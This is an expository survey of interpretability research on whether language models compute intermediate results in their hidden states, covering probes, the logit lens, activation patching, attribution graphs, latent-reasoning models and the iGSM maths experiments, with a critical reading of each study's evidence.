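Testing on new inputs can rule out a method that makes characteristic mistakes, as chaining numbers does, but it can't distinguish between two methods that give the same answer to every question. For example, testing on more sums would never show that Zarechnev's network detects carries and alexlitz's doesn't.

In most of the tests above, the models also wrote out their working, so their scores measure what they can do with the help of text. We can't infer from those scores what the models could work out in a single forward pass. Researchers also can't tell from the written steps which intermediate results the network computes internally, and have to examine the hidden states to find out.

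## What would show that a network represents an intermediate result

Suppose a model answers "Mary" to "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" without writing anything first. To show that it first identified Bob's mother, Carol, researchers have to find a representation of Carol in its hidden states and then show that the answer depends on that representation. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

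| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read "Carol" from the hidden states | The hidden states contain nothing about Carol | The reading tool may have worked her out itself |
| They can't read her nearly as well from an untrained network, or after scrambling the labels | The tool did all the work | The model may not use her |
| "Carol" appears before "Mary" does | The model found Mary first and Carol afterwards | Carol and Mary may come from separate processes |
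| Swapping Carol for Dana changes the answer to Dana's boss | Carol has no effect on the answer | The model may normally rely on another route as well |
| Removing Carol breaks the answer | Another route is enough on its own | The removal may have damaged something else |

### Training a probe to find Carol

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, while the model itself stays fixed. To look for Bob's mother, they could run the model on thousands of questions about different people, save the hidden state at the word "mother" each time, and train the probe to name the right woman. The usual kind, a linear probe, only multiplies and adds:

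scores = W × h

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of adjustable weights, and each candidate gets one score. The probe's guess is the candidate with the highest score. Researchers keep probes this simple so that most of the computation happens in the model rather than in the probe.

Even a simple probe can do some of the computation itself, though. Attention has brought information about Bob to the word "mother", so the probe could learn that Bob goes with Carol even if the model never retrieved her. To check for this, researchers can shuffle the labels, so that Bob's "mother" is now Dana, and train a second probe. If it learns the false mothers as well as the first probe learned the true ones, it is acting as a lookup table. As another check, researchers can train a probe on an untrained network, whose hidden states may distinguish Bob from Tom but can't contain facts about either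 man's mother.

Neither check shows that the model uses Carol to answer the question. Texts that mention Bob's mother often go on to name her, so a model trained to predict text may retrieve her name whatever the question is.

### Reading a hidden state as a word

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final matrix, which normally gives the top layer's token scores (logits), to a hidden state from a lower layer:

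probabilities = softmax(U × norm(h(ℓ)))

U is the final matrix, h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and "norm" is a standard rescaling step. On Bob's question, the lens might show "Carol" at the word "mother" in layer 12 and "Mary" at the word "boss" in layer 25. We would expect this order if the model computed "Carol" first.

The logit lens has no trainable weights of its own, so it can't learn facts such as who someone's mother is. But it can only read information that a lower layer encodes in the same way as the top layer. It also reads only single tokens, so researchers usually have to look for the first token of a longer name.

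In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they measured the probability of "Stevie" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then changed either the song to "Thriller" or "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether "Stevie" was more probable after the original phrase, which would happen half the time by chance. When they changed the name or title (here, the song), the original phrase gave the higher probability for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, at the best layer. When they changed the relationship (here, "the singer"), the figures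 were 63% and 76%.

For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie". They then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They didn't look for the true answer because a model can use what it has learned about Stevie Wonder and still be wrong about his mother. The prediction moved closer for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest. For an untrained network, the figure was about 50%.

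Some types of question gave much stronger results. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. The 80% in the paper's abstract is the threshold for each hop separately, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One type that did well in all three models was about the national anthem of a country that the prompt identifies only by its president.

Across all types, both tests succeeded together on at most 46% of prompts in the smallest model. That is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but the tests had separate success rates of 71% and 64%, so they would both succeed on about 45% of prompts even if they were unrelated. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that the model uses the intermediate result on the same prompts where it retrieves it. The evidence is also weaker because the second test counts any movement in the right direction, however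 small.

Another problem is that the smallest model's 71% comes from the last layer, too late for the network to use. At that layer, the lens gives the ordinary probability that "Stevie" is the next word, and a name is a natural continuation of "the singer of 'Superstition'".

Yang and colleagues looked at one layer at a time and at only the first token of each name, so they may have missed reasoning spread across several layers or tokens. Evidence for the first hop became stronger in larger models but evidence for the second didn't, so the larger models may have been better at retrieving bridge entities without being better at using them.

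### Swapping one value for another

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. Suppose Tom's mother is Dana and Dana's boss is Peter. Researchers ask the model "Who is the boss of Tom's mother?" and save the hidden state at "mother". They then ask the same question about Bob, which the model normally answers with "Mary", and insert the saved state at the same layer and position. If the answer changes from Mary to Peter, the model uses something in that hidden state.

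The inserted state contains information about both Tom and Dana, so the model might be using Tom rather than Dana. To check, researchers can take the hidden state from a question that reaches Dana another way, such as "Who is the chess club treasurer's boss?" If Dana is the treasurer and the answer still changes to Peter, the change can't come from information about Tom. They can also insert the hidden state from a question about Bob's sister. She has the same mother, so the answer should stay "Mary".

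In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used a systematic version of this idea, called causal scrubbing. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees. Each tree branches down from a root and has 16 numbered points. The model receives a list of the connections, a goal at the end of one branch, and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got 99.7% of 15,000 new ones right.

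The path's first step requires the most work. Suppose the connections include 7→3, 7→12, 3→9 and 9→1, the root is 7 and the goal is 1. The model has to choose between 3 and 12, and the only sure way is to trace the path back from the goal. That path goes from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7, so the correct choice is 3. The model has to make this choice in one forward pass, before it has written the 9.

The researchers found that the model does work backwards. Its first layer records, at the end point of each connection, which point is above it. A probe for complete connections scored 0.11 before that layer and 1.00 after it, so the layer had added the information that the probe detected. Starting from the goal, each later layer climbs one step. In the example, layer 2 finds 9 and layer 3 finds 3. Six layers can therefore climb at most five steps.

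If this account is right, the attention output of layer ℓ should depend only on the point ℓ − 1 steps above the goal. To test this, the researchers chose pairs of trees that share that point and replaced the layer's attention output for one tree with its output for the other. They measured how much of the model's performance survived:

share kept = (L(scrubbed) − L(random)) / (L(model) − L(random))

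L is the average loss, and "random" means giving every token the same score. For example, if the loss is 3 for random guessing, 0.1 for the intact model and 0.2 after the replacement, the model has kept 2.8/2.9, or about 97%, of its performance. The measured figure was close to 100% for paths of up to five steps.

On longer paths, the model also builds partial paths at spare positions, such as commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. A probe could read these partial paths with a score of about 0.93. Replacing them with partial paths from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps, hardly any at five, and a clear effect on longer ones. The model therefore uses them when climbing five steps isn't enough. As a fallback, it guesses, favouring points directly below its current position that have further branches below them.

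Brinkmann and colleagues provide unusually complete evidence. They predicted which value each layer would hold, found those values, and showed that the network's answers depended on them. But the network is tiny and learned only one task, and they analysed it only on lists that give the connections in a particular order. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) deals with one-layer transformers that write out the path from goal to root before reversing it, so the same intermediate results appear in the text they produce.

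### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can't examine a large language model this completely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs, which map the main influences on a single answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

An attribution graph starts from a replacement model, whose parts are easier to interpret. Neurons in a language model's feed-forward networks tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for those networks with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas. On each prompt, the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, and correction terms make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers then calculate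 how strongly each feature influences the others and the output, discard the weak links, and group similar features by hand.

For Bob's question, the graph might have links from "Bob" and "mother" to "Carol", and from "Carol" and "boss" to "Mary". A direct link from "Bob" to "Mary" would suggest a shortcut or a stored answer.

The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together led to Austin. Other links formed a shortcut alongside these two steps.

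The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals, but suppressing the features for "capital" hardly changed the Texas features. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for California, which they had found in a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

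A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model must have later steps that take a state and produce its capital. But the swap doesn't show how much that link normally contributes. The researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which goes further than removing them. They also had to intervene more strongly to swap in places that weren't US states, perhaps because those places fit less well into the model's usual steps.

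Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their study is therefore strong evidence that a commercial model can reason through an intermediate result in a single forward pass, but we can't infer from it how often this happens. Yang and colleagues studied many thousands of prompts but used much weaker tests.

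More recent work on Claude looks for intermediate results in general, not just in single examples. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares part of the model's processing to the thoughts that people can describe and deliberately use. The researchers read this part with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. According to a summary titled *Global Workspace in LLMs*, the lens finds the directions in a hidden state that correspond to what the model is ready to put into words, and these directions also carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. Goltsev (2026) reports in *The Model's Inner Stage* that removing them stops flexible reasoning but leaves the model able to write fluently, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for the loss of reasoning. But removing all the directions together can't show which intermediate result a particular answer needed.

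### Models trained to reason in hidden states

Researchers have often found the expected intermediate steps in small models that feed hidden states back in as inputs, where such steps might seem especially hard to read.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on two small language models. In one question from the school maths test, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find the total time. The standard solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers applied the final matrix to each hidden state that the model fed back, and checked whether these numbers appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens in an order that the calculation allows.

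When the models answered correctly, the researchers found a complete standard solution for 65% to 93% of questions, allowing numbers from the question to count. Without those numbers, the figure for three of the four models was 8% to 17%, because those models mostly encoded results and not the numbers that went into them. With ten candidates at every position, some matches would occur by luck, so the researchers also searched for solutions to other questions with the same number of steps. The best of five such solutions appeared 2% to 8% of the time. When the models answered incorrectly, the correct solution still appeared for 24% to 36% of questions.

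They also tested whether the readings changed as expected when they changed the numbers in the question. If Carmen had solved 4 crosswords, for example, the 30 should become 40. They made three such changes for each step. For 93% of the questions the best model answered correctly, they could find a solution in which every step passed at least one of these tests. For 67%, they could find one in which every step passed all three. This shows that the readings depend on the question, but not that the model's answer depends on the readings.

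### Numbers that are readable but not needed

On two logic tests, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers cut out all the extra hidden states. The models must have worked out the answer while processing the question, or found a way to guess it, so any steps that researchers could read in the extra states would have been unnecessary. (On school maths, the models did need at least some of them.)

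Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found that a simple linear map could approximately convert such hidden states into the states the model has when it writes its steps. They describe the hidden states as faithful encodings of the reasoning. But removing all of them changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting them from one question to another changed 2.5%, while transplanting written steps changed 95%. So although the hidden states were readable, the model relied on them far less than on its written steps in these tests.

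A model may still use a value even if one intervention on it has no effect. The CODI experiments in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* are an example. In the simplest task, the model gets three numbers. It has to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, all modulo 50. For 6, 9 and 4, the bridge value is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

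CODI feeds back six hidden states before it answers. Probes could read the bridge value from all six with almost perfect accuracy, compared with 2% by chance. The researchers then swapped in hidden states from problems with the same last number but a different bridge value. If the new bridge value is 12, for example, the answer should change from 21 to 49. Swapping the first state produced the expected new answer 80% of the time, while swapping the fifth did so 0.5% of the time and swapping the sixth never did.

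Swapping the last two states probably had no effect because the model could still use the earlier copies. The late copies can also support the answer. When the researchers blocked attention so that the answer position could draw on only one of the six states, the model still got 47% of problems right with the fifth and 28% with the sixth. Blocking all six, along with the markers before and after them, cut accuracy to 3.8%.

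The same problem affects tests that remove a value. If a model finds both Carol and a direct link from Bob to Mary, removing Carol may not change the answer, even though the model normally uses her. If removing her does make the answer wrong, the test shows that the model needs her, which is a stronger claim than that it represents her.

### Why the steps vanish for prime numbers

Researchers could usually read both intermediate values from CODI on three-step problems. On problems with four or more steps, including those with 31, they could reliably read only the last one or two. When they changed the modulus from 50 to a prime, such as 41, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value became unreadable.

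The reason seems to be that some multiplications destroy information. Modulo 50, multiplying by 25 gives 0 for any even number and 25 for any odd one, so the next value depends only on whether the previous one was odd or even. In general, multiplying by x modulo m merges the possible values into groups of size

d = gcd(x, m)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If d is 1, every value stays distinct. Of the 49 multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and therefore lose information. With a long problem, the model can often work out the last value from the last few numbers and very little about the rest. For a prime modulus, no multiplier from 1 up to the modulus minus 1 loses anything, so the model has to keep track of every step.

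In a 31-step problem modulo 50, reading the last intermediate value doesn't show that the model computed all the earlier ones, because it may not have needed them. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where they could control how much information each step destroyed, so the effect isn't specific to remainder arithmetic.

The training method also affects what researchers can read. CODI learns alongside a version of itself that writes out every step. When the researchers removed both the training on written steps and the training that aligned the hidden states with it, they could no longer read the values. Readable steps in CODI are therefore weak evidence that a model without such training would encode its steps the same way.

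With a prime modulus, the model is less accurate and the intermediate value is harder to read from the network, so the simplest explanation is that the model didn't compute the value. If accuracy had stayed high, failing to find the value would be much harder to interpret, since the model could have used a different method or encoded the value in a form the tools can't read.

### Correct solutions behind wrong answers

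A model may represent something useful and still get the answer wrong. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on 1,319 school maths questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 84.6% right when it wrote out its steps, but only 8.7% when told to give just the answer. The researchers took the hidden state of a single token from the written solution and inserted it into the answer-only run. For 99.5% of questions, at least one of these insertions led to the right answer. These included all but six of the roughly 200 questions the model had got wrong with written steps.

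The figure is high partly because the researchers made many attempts on each problem. They tried every token of the written solution at about half of the model's 32 layers, so a 150-token solution allowed about 2,400 attempts, and one success was enough. They also replaced the hidden states behind the successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, and 20.7% of those patches still worked, so the content of the hidden state usually matters, but not always.

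It is also unclear what that content is. After a patch, the model sometimes wrote out full steps despite the instruction not to, and then it was right 62.5% of the time. When it gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, not far above its usual 8.7%. Hidden states from verbs worked more often than those from the results of calculations, the reverse of what we would expect if the patches were supplying a finished solution. Many patches probably just prompted the model to start reasoning in writing, and a new attempt can succeed even if the first one failed.

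Mehrafarin and colleagues have shown that hidden states from a failed solution can trigger a successful one, but not that those states already contain the answer.

### When researchers find nothing

A model may represent the intermediate result, Carol, even if a probe can't find it. A linear probe will miss it if the model encodes it nonlinearly or spreads it over several tokens. The logit lens will miss it if the lower layers encode it differently from the top layer.

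Researchers may also miss a representation by looking at the wrong token. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance. Before it wrote the second line of one couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active as possible last words. Changing these features altered the rhyme only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. They say that the model may not have planned in the others, or that their tool may have lacked features for the planned words.

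A search for an intermediate result may also fail because the network uses a different one from the one expected. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, does modular addition without ever computing the ordinary sum. A failed search for one expected value is therefore poor evidence that the network does no intermediate work. Sometimes a different kind of measurement helps. Johnston and colleagues found evidence of two-hop reasoning by measuring how much information their models could store, where probes had failed to find it.

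Failing to find an intermediate result is stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent it if the same tool finds such results on similar questions in the same model. In work that Pan and colleagues review, when the model combined two facts, researchers could find the entity linking them (the bridge entity) inside the model, but they couldn't on questions where it seemed to take a shortcut. Because the tool could detect bridge entities in that model, a shortcut explains the failures better than a weak tool does.

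## A small model trained on more kinds of maths problem than it could store

In *Grade-School Math and the Hidden Reasoning Process* (2024), Ye, Xu, Allen-Zhu and Li combined the argument from size with a look inside the network. They trained a small language model only on computer-generated maths problems, of far more kinds than it could store, then checked every line of its solutions and probed its hidden states. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment, with weaker results on the longest problems.

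### One problem from start to finish

A program generates each problem in the iGSM dataset from a graph. It first picks items from a hierarchy, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks, and sets which items can contain which. It then draws arrows to show which quantities depend on which others. Finally, it describes each quantity in a sentence, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.

One example in the paper has six sentences about two schools, and asks how many backpacks Central High has. Written as equations, they are:

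- film studios at Riverview High = 5 × (backpacks per film studio + daypacks per dance studio)
- daypacks per film studio = 12 + messenger bags per film studio + film studios at Central High
- film studios at Central High = daypacks per dance studio + messenger bags per film studio
- dance studios at Riverview High = the sum of four other quantities
- daypacks per dance studio = 17
- messenger bags per film studio = 13

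All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 30 becomes 7. The solution takes six lines.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Daypacks per dance studio | given | 17 |
| Messenger bags per film studio | given | 13 |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 |
| Daypacks per film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 | 9 |
| Backpacks per film studio | 9 + 13 | 22 |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 |

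The two sentences about Riverview High are irrelevant. No sentence explains how to get the last two quantities, so the model has to learn from other problems that daypacks and messenger bags are both backpacks, and that it should multiply the backpacks in each studio by the number of studios. The fourth line needs two additions, so this problem has seven operations.

The solutions in the training data look like the table. They compute only the quantities the question needs, one at a time and in a workable order. The model learns to write such a solution before its answer, so it uses a chain of thought.

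Using remainders keeps the arithmetic easy, so that the model's mistakes come from reasoning rather than calculation. The addition, subtraction and multiplication tables for 23 numbers have 1,587 entries, or about 7,200 bits. The model has room for thousands of copies of these tables, so it may well look up the result of each operation, as the person with Levesque's Book B does. The interesting question is how it selects the operations and their order.

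### Seven billion templates

To count the kinds of problem, Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template by removing the numbers and names but keeping how each quantity depends on earlier ones. For example, solutions that begin "x = 11, y = x" and "p = 4, q = p" have the same template up to that point.

The researchers estimated the number of templates from how rarely templates repeat. If M randomly generated problems all have different templates, there are probably at least about M² templates. This method gives at least 7 billion templates for 15-operation solutions in the medium set, and at least 90 trillion for 21-operation solutions in the hard set.

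The main model has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store about 250 million bits. That is one bit for every 28 templates in the medium set, or one for every 360,000 in the hard set. Training can't have covered most of the templates either. It used about 51 million stretches of text for each set, which is only about 500 million problems even at ten per stretch.

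The researchers also used different templates for training and testing. They converted each template to a number and divided it by 23. They used templates with a remainder below 17 for training and the rest for testing. A model that gets the test problems right therefore can't be recalling their templates. But changing one step of a solution produces a new template, so a test problem can still closely resemble a training problem. The split doesn't rule out the possibility that the model joins familiar fragments, as Dziri and colleagues suspected GPT-3 of doing.

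### Problems longer than any in training

The model trained on the medium set solved 99.9% of problems with up to 15 operations, where a solution counted only if every step was correct. Ye and colleagues then tested it on problems with 20 to 23 operations, more than any problem in its training data had. According to a shorter 2025 version of the paper, the texts were about as long as those in training, so only the reasoning was longer.

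*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same recipe. The table compares the share of fully correct solutions.

| Operations | Original | Repeat | Repeat, trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 77.0% | 83.9% |
| 21 | 87.9% | 68.1% | 73.6% |
| 22 | 84.0% | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| 23 | 76.8% | 39.7% | 41.3% |

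The original model's success on new templates is still well supported, but its success on longer problems is much less certain. Two runs of the same recipe differed by about ten points at 23 operations, so chance probably explains part of the 37-point gap, but hardly all of it. Even the lower figures show some ability to solve problems longer than those in training.

Checking only the final answers would have given the repeat a higher score, 58.0% at 23 operations, but almost a third of those correct answers came with invalid steps. In some cases the model used the wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, or multiplied a wrong value by zero.

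The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), called the training and test sets "extremely unnatural". One problem, for example, calculates a number of film studios by adding up daypacks and messenger bags. This doesn't affect whether a small network can solve such problems without storing them, but it does limit what we can conclude from the result about models trained on ordinary text.

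Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested a more realistic case by mixing half a million iGSM problems into the ordinary training text of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The problems had up to ten operations and made up 0.09% of the text. The model got 99.6% of one-step problems right, but only 40.4% with six steps and 9.1% with ten. At 11 and 12 steps, it got 7.2% and 6.4%, slightly above the 4.3% expected from guessing. Bordt and Pawelczyk say this isn't due to shortcuts, but they support the claim with a single well-solved example. A model with 179 million parameters did poorly even on the easiest problems. The strong original results therefore depend on a model that spends all its training on one kind of problem. (Researchers still use iGSM in such controlled studies, including *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*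 (2026).)

### Leaving out what the question doesn't need

There are too many templates for the model to store in a table, but it could still use a simple rule. For example, it could compute any quantity whose inputs it already has, and continue until it reaches the one in the question. This rule works for every problem in the set, whatever its length, and requires no planning, but it wastes steps on quantities the answer doesn't depend on. In the school problem, it might compute the number of film studios at Riverview High.

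Ye and colleagues' model almost never did this. Its correct solutions contained at most 0.01 unneeded quantities on average, so it must have had a way to tell which quantities mattered. Ye and colleagues concluded that the model plans its solution before writing it.

Puduppully and colleagues question this conclusion. They point out that half of the problems with 20 operations contain no irrelevant information, so many problems give a model little chance to compute unneeded quantities. They also trained a model on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its solutions had no unneeded quantities, compared with 99.9% for the normal model. This shows that models learn to write short solutions from their training data. But to imitate those solutions, the normal model still has to identify which quantities are needed in each new problem.

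Their other, more serious objection is that the training questions always ask for the last quantity in the main chain of calculations. A model could therefore learn to calculate to the end of that chain without working out what the question requires. To test this, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. For example, if the school problem asks for the daypacks per film studio, the last two lines of the solution are unnecessary.

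With 20 operations, the share of correct solutions containing an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more unneeded quantities, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities in the solutions were on the way to the old end of the chain, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of those available, so the model does tend to compute quantities that lead there.

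Over 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps. A model that always completed the old chain would do much worse, but one that followed the chain and stopped at the quantity in the question would do better, so the test doesn't fully distinguish following the chain this way from planning.

### Asking the network about one quantity at a time

To look for the plan inside the model, Ye and colleagues trained probes for six questions about quantities A and B.

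| Probe | Question | When they asked it |
|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | Does the answer require A? | Before the first solution step |
| dep(A, B) | Does A depend on B, directly or through other quantities? | Before the solution, and before the question if it comes last |
| known(A) | Has the solution already computed A? | Between solution steps |
| value(A) | What is A's value, if already computed? | Between solution steps |
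| can_next(A) | Are all of A's inputs available? | Between solution steps |
| nece_next(A) | Are A's inputs available, and does the answer require A? | Between solution steps |

An ordinary probe reads a fixed property from a hidden state. Here the property concerns a quantity that the researchers choose, so the input has to name that quantity. They cut off the text at the point of interest and add the quantity's name between two special markers. They then run the model on this text, and a linear classifier reads the top layer's hidden state at the closing marker.

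The model wasn't trained on such questions, so the researchers also allowed a small change to its input. If E is the embedding table, which gives each token its starting hidden state, they replaced it with

E′ = E + U × V

where U has only eight columns and V has only eight rows. This allows far fewer changes than adjusting every entry of E separately. They trained U, V and the classifier, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

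The probe for needed quantities was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations, and 94.7% with 23. The probe for dependencies, tested on the medium set with the question at the end, was at least 99% accurate on both "yes" and "no" cases. Accuracy on both matters because always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time. The same method did much worse on an untrained network, so the probes' small trained parts can't account for all of the accuracy.

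The probe shows that the network can work out whether a quantity is needed without writing any steps. Ye and colleagues go slightly further and infer that the model has the full list of needed quantities before it writes a word. But the network processes each quantity's name with all its layers before the classifier reads the result, so it might work out whether that quantity is needed only when the name appears.

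The researchers were surprised that the probes could recover dependencies even for quantities that the solution never uses. They suggest that this could be an early sign of general intelligence, since the training solutions don't require it. But when the question comes at the end, the hidden states for the earlier sentences can't draw on it, so it is useful to compute dependencies that any question might need. This doesn't explain why the probes also did well when the question came at the start.

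Ye and colleagues used probes without the follow-up activation patching that *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies to rhyme in larger models, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

### When the probe and the solution are both wrong

The model's mistakes are the best evidence that the probes detect something relevant. When the researchers changed the question on problems with 15 operations, the model's correct solutions included 332 unneeded quantities. Before the first step, the probe had wrongly marked 68% of these as needed, though it was wrong about only 6.6% of all quantities in such problems.

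In wrong solutions, the model often wrote a quantity at the first incorrect step that it couldn't yet compute or didn't need. The nece_next probe classified that quantity as needed and ready to compute in about half of these cases, although it was 98% to 99% accurate overall. Many mistakes therefore seem to come from a faulty plan rather than random slips in writing.

Even so, a probe error doesn't reliably predict that the model will write an unneeded quantity. If each problem has ten quantities, an error rate of 6.6% gives about 2,700 wrong readings over the 4,096 test problems. The model wrote only 332 unneeded quantities, so most of the probe's errors weren't followed by one. Some of those errors would have been needed quantities that the probe marked as unneeded. The link is also only a correlation, since a confusing problem could cause errors in the probe and the model separately.

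### What the model does without writing

The model writes out its arithmetic, but its solutions leave out how it traced back from the question to find which quantities it needs, so it has to do that reasoning in its hidden states. In the school problem, the first line gives the number of daypacks per dance studio. To work out that it needs this number, the model has to link Central High's backpacks to its film studios, and the film studios to the daypacks.

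The model may also do some arithmetic silently. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model of the same size to give only the answer, with these results:

| Operations | Correct with no written steps | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 84.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 100% |
| 12 | 40.9% | 100% |
| 15 | 24.7% | 98.8% |

Always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time, because multiplying by zero is common in these problems. So the silent model did only slightly better than guessing on problems with 15 operations, but it hardly needed written steps for short problems.

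Written steps can even be irrelevant to the answer. Another model learned from problems paired with solutions to different problems, so none of the steps it wrote were valid. It still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, and 82% of problems across the training range. Valid steps clearly helped on long problems, though.

### Deep and narrow against shallow and wide

Silent planning has to happen within the network's layers. Ye and colleagues trained models with different numbers of layers on the hard set, whose training problems have up to 21 operations. The table shows some of their results for problems with the question at the end. Width is how many numbers each hidden state contains, and size is relative to the smaller models, which all have similar parameter counts.

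| Layers | Width | Size | 21 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 2 | 71.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 960 | 1 | 99.1% | 82.2% |
| 12 | 768 | 1 | 99.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 | 640 | 1 | 99.6% | 88.5% |
| 20 | 576 | 1 | 99.8% | 87.4% |
| 20 | 832 | 2 | 99.8% | 90.9% |

The model with 16 narrow layers did far better than the one with four wide layers, although it had about half as many parameters. Most of the improvement came between four and eight layers. The differences beyond eight layers were small enough that chance could explain them.

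Probing each layer separately suggests why depth helps. In a 20-layer model, probes of the lower layers could identify needed quantities close to the question, while probes of higher layers could also identify those further back. We would expect this if the model works backwards through the dependencies, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model does through trees. Ye and colleagues don't claim that each step back takes one layer, since a single layer might handle several steps.

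Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, separated depth from parameter count by running the same layer repeatedly. They used a simpler version of iGSM, with symbols in place of sentences and arithmetic modulo 7. A one-layer model got 24.5% right, where guessing would get at least 14%. Running that layer eight times raised accuracy to 73.2%, the same as a model with eight different layers, which together had eight times as many parameters as the single layer. On this task, extra parameters didn't help once the model had enough sequential steps.

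Depth isn't equally important for every task. In *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025), models with 100,000 parameters were about equally accurate whether they had one wide layer or ten narrow ones. Ye and colleagues expect that a shallower model would be enough for iGSM if the training solutions also included the search back from the question, as in "I need X, X depends on Y, so I'll compute Y first".

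## Two-step questions about facts, and why facts may have to be stored twice

To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to retrieve two facts from its parameters, whereas a school maths problem states the facts needed to solve it. Most parameters are used in only one layer, so if the model identifies Bob's mother, Carol, in layer 10, it can't then use a record of Carol's boss stored in layer 5. A model that answers such questions in a single forward pass may therefore have to store many facts twice, which makes its size important again.

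### Three ways to store the answers

Suppose there are N people, and each person has R different relationships, each with one randomly chosen person. Identifying one person out of N takes log₂ N bits. Johnston and colleagues compare three ways to answer every two-hop question about these people.

A model that stores every answer separately needs an entry for each combination of a person and two relationships:

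separate answers = N × R² × log₂ N bits

A model that combines single facts needs only N × R entries, but in one forward pass it needs them in both lower and higher layers:

two copies = 2 × N × R × log₂ N bits

If the model can use the same stored facts for both hops, half of that is enough:

one copy = N × R × log₂ N bits

The table gives the results for 1,000 people and 17 relationships.

| Method | Entries | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
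|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer stored separately | 289,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Two copies of the facts | 34,000 | 339,000 | 170,000 |
| One copy, used twice | 17,000 | 169,000 | 85,000 |

These figures exclude the storage needed for the names, which is the same for all three methods. They are based on the capacity of 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

A model with 500,000 parameters would be too small to store the separate answers but could easily hold two copies of the facts. One with 120,000 parameters would have room for only one copy, so it would probably have to write "Carol" first to answer every question. Her name would then be an input to the bottom layer, and the same layers could look up both facts.

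Combining facts saves more space when there are more relationships. With R relationships, storing every fact twice takes 2/R as much space as storing each two-step answer separately, so the saving is zero with two relationships, half with four and 88% with 17.

### Measuring storage to identify the method

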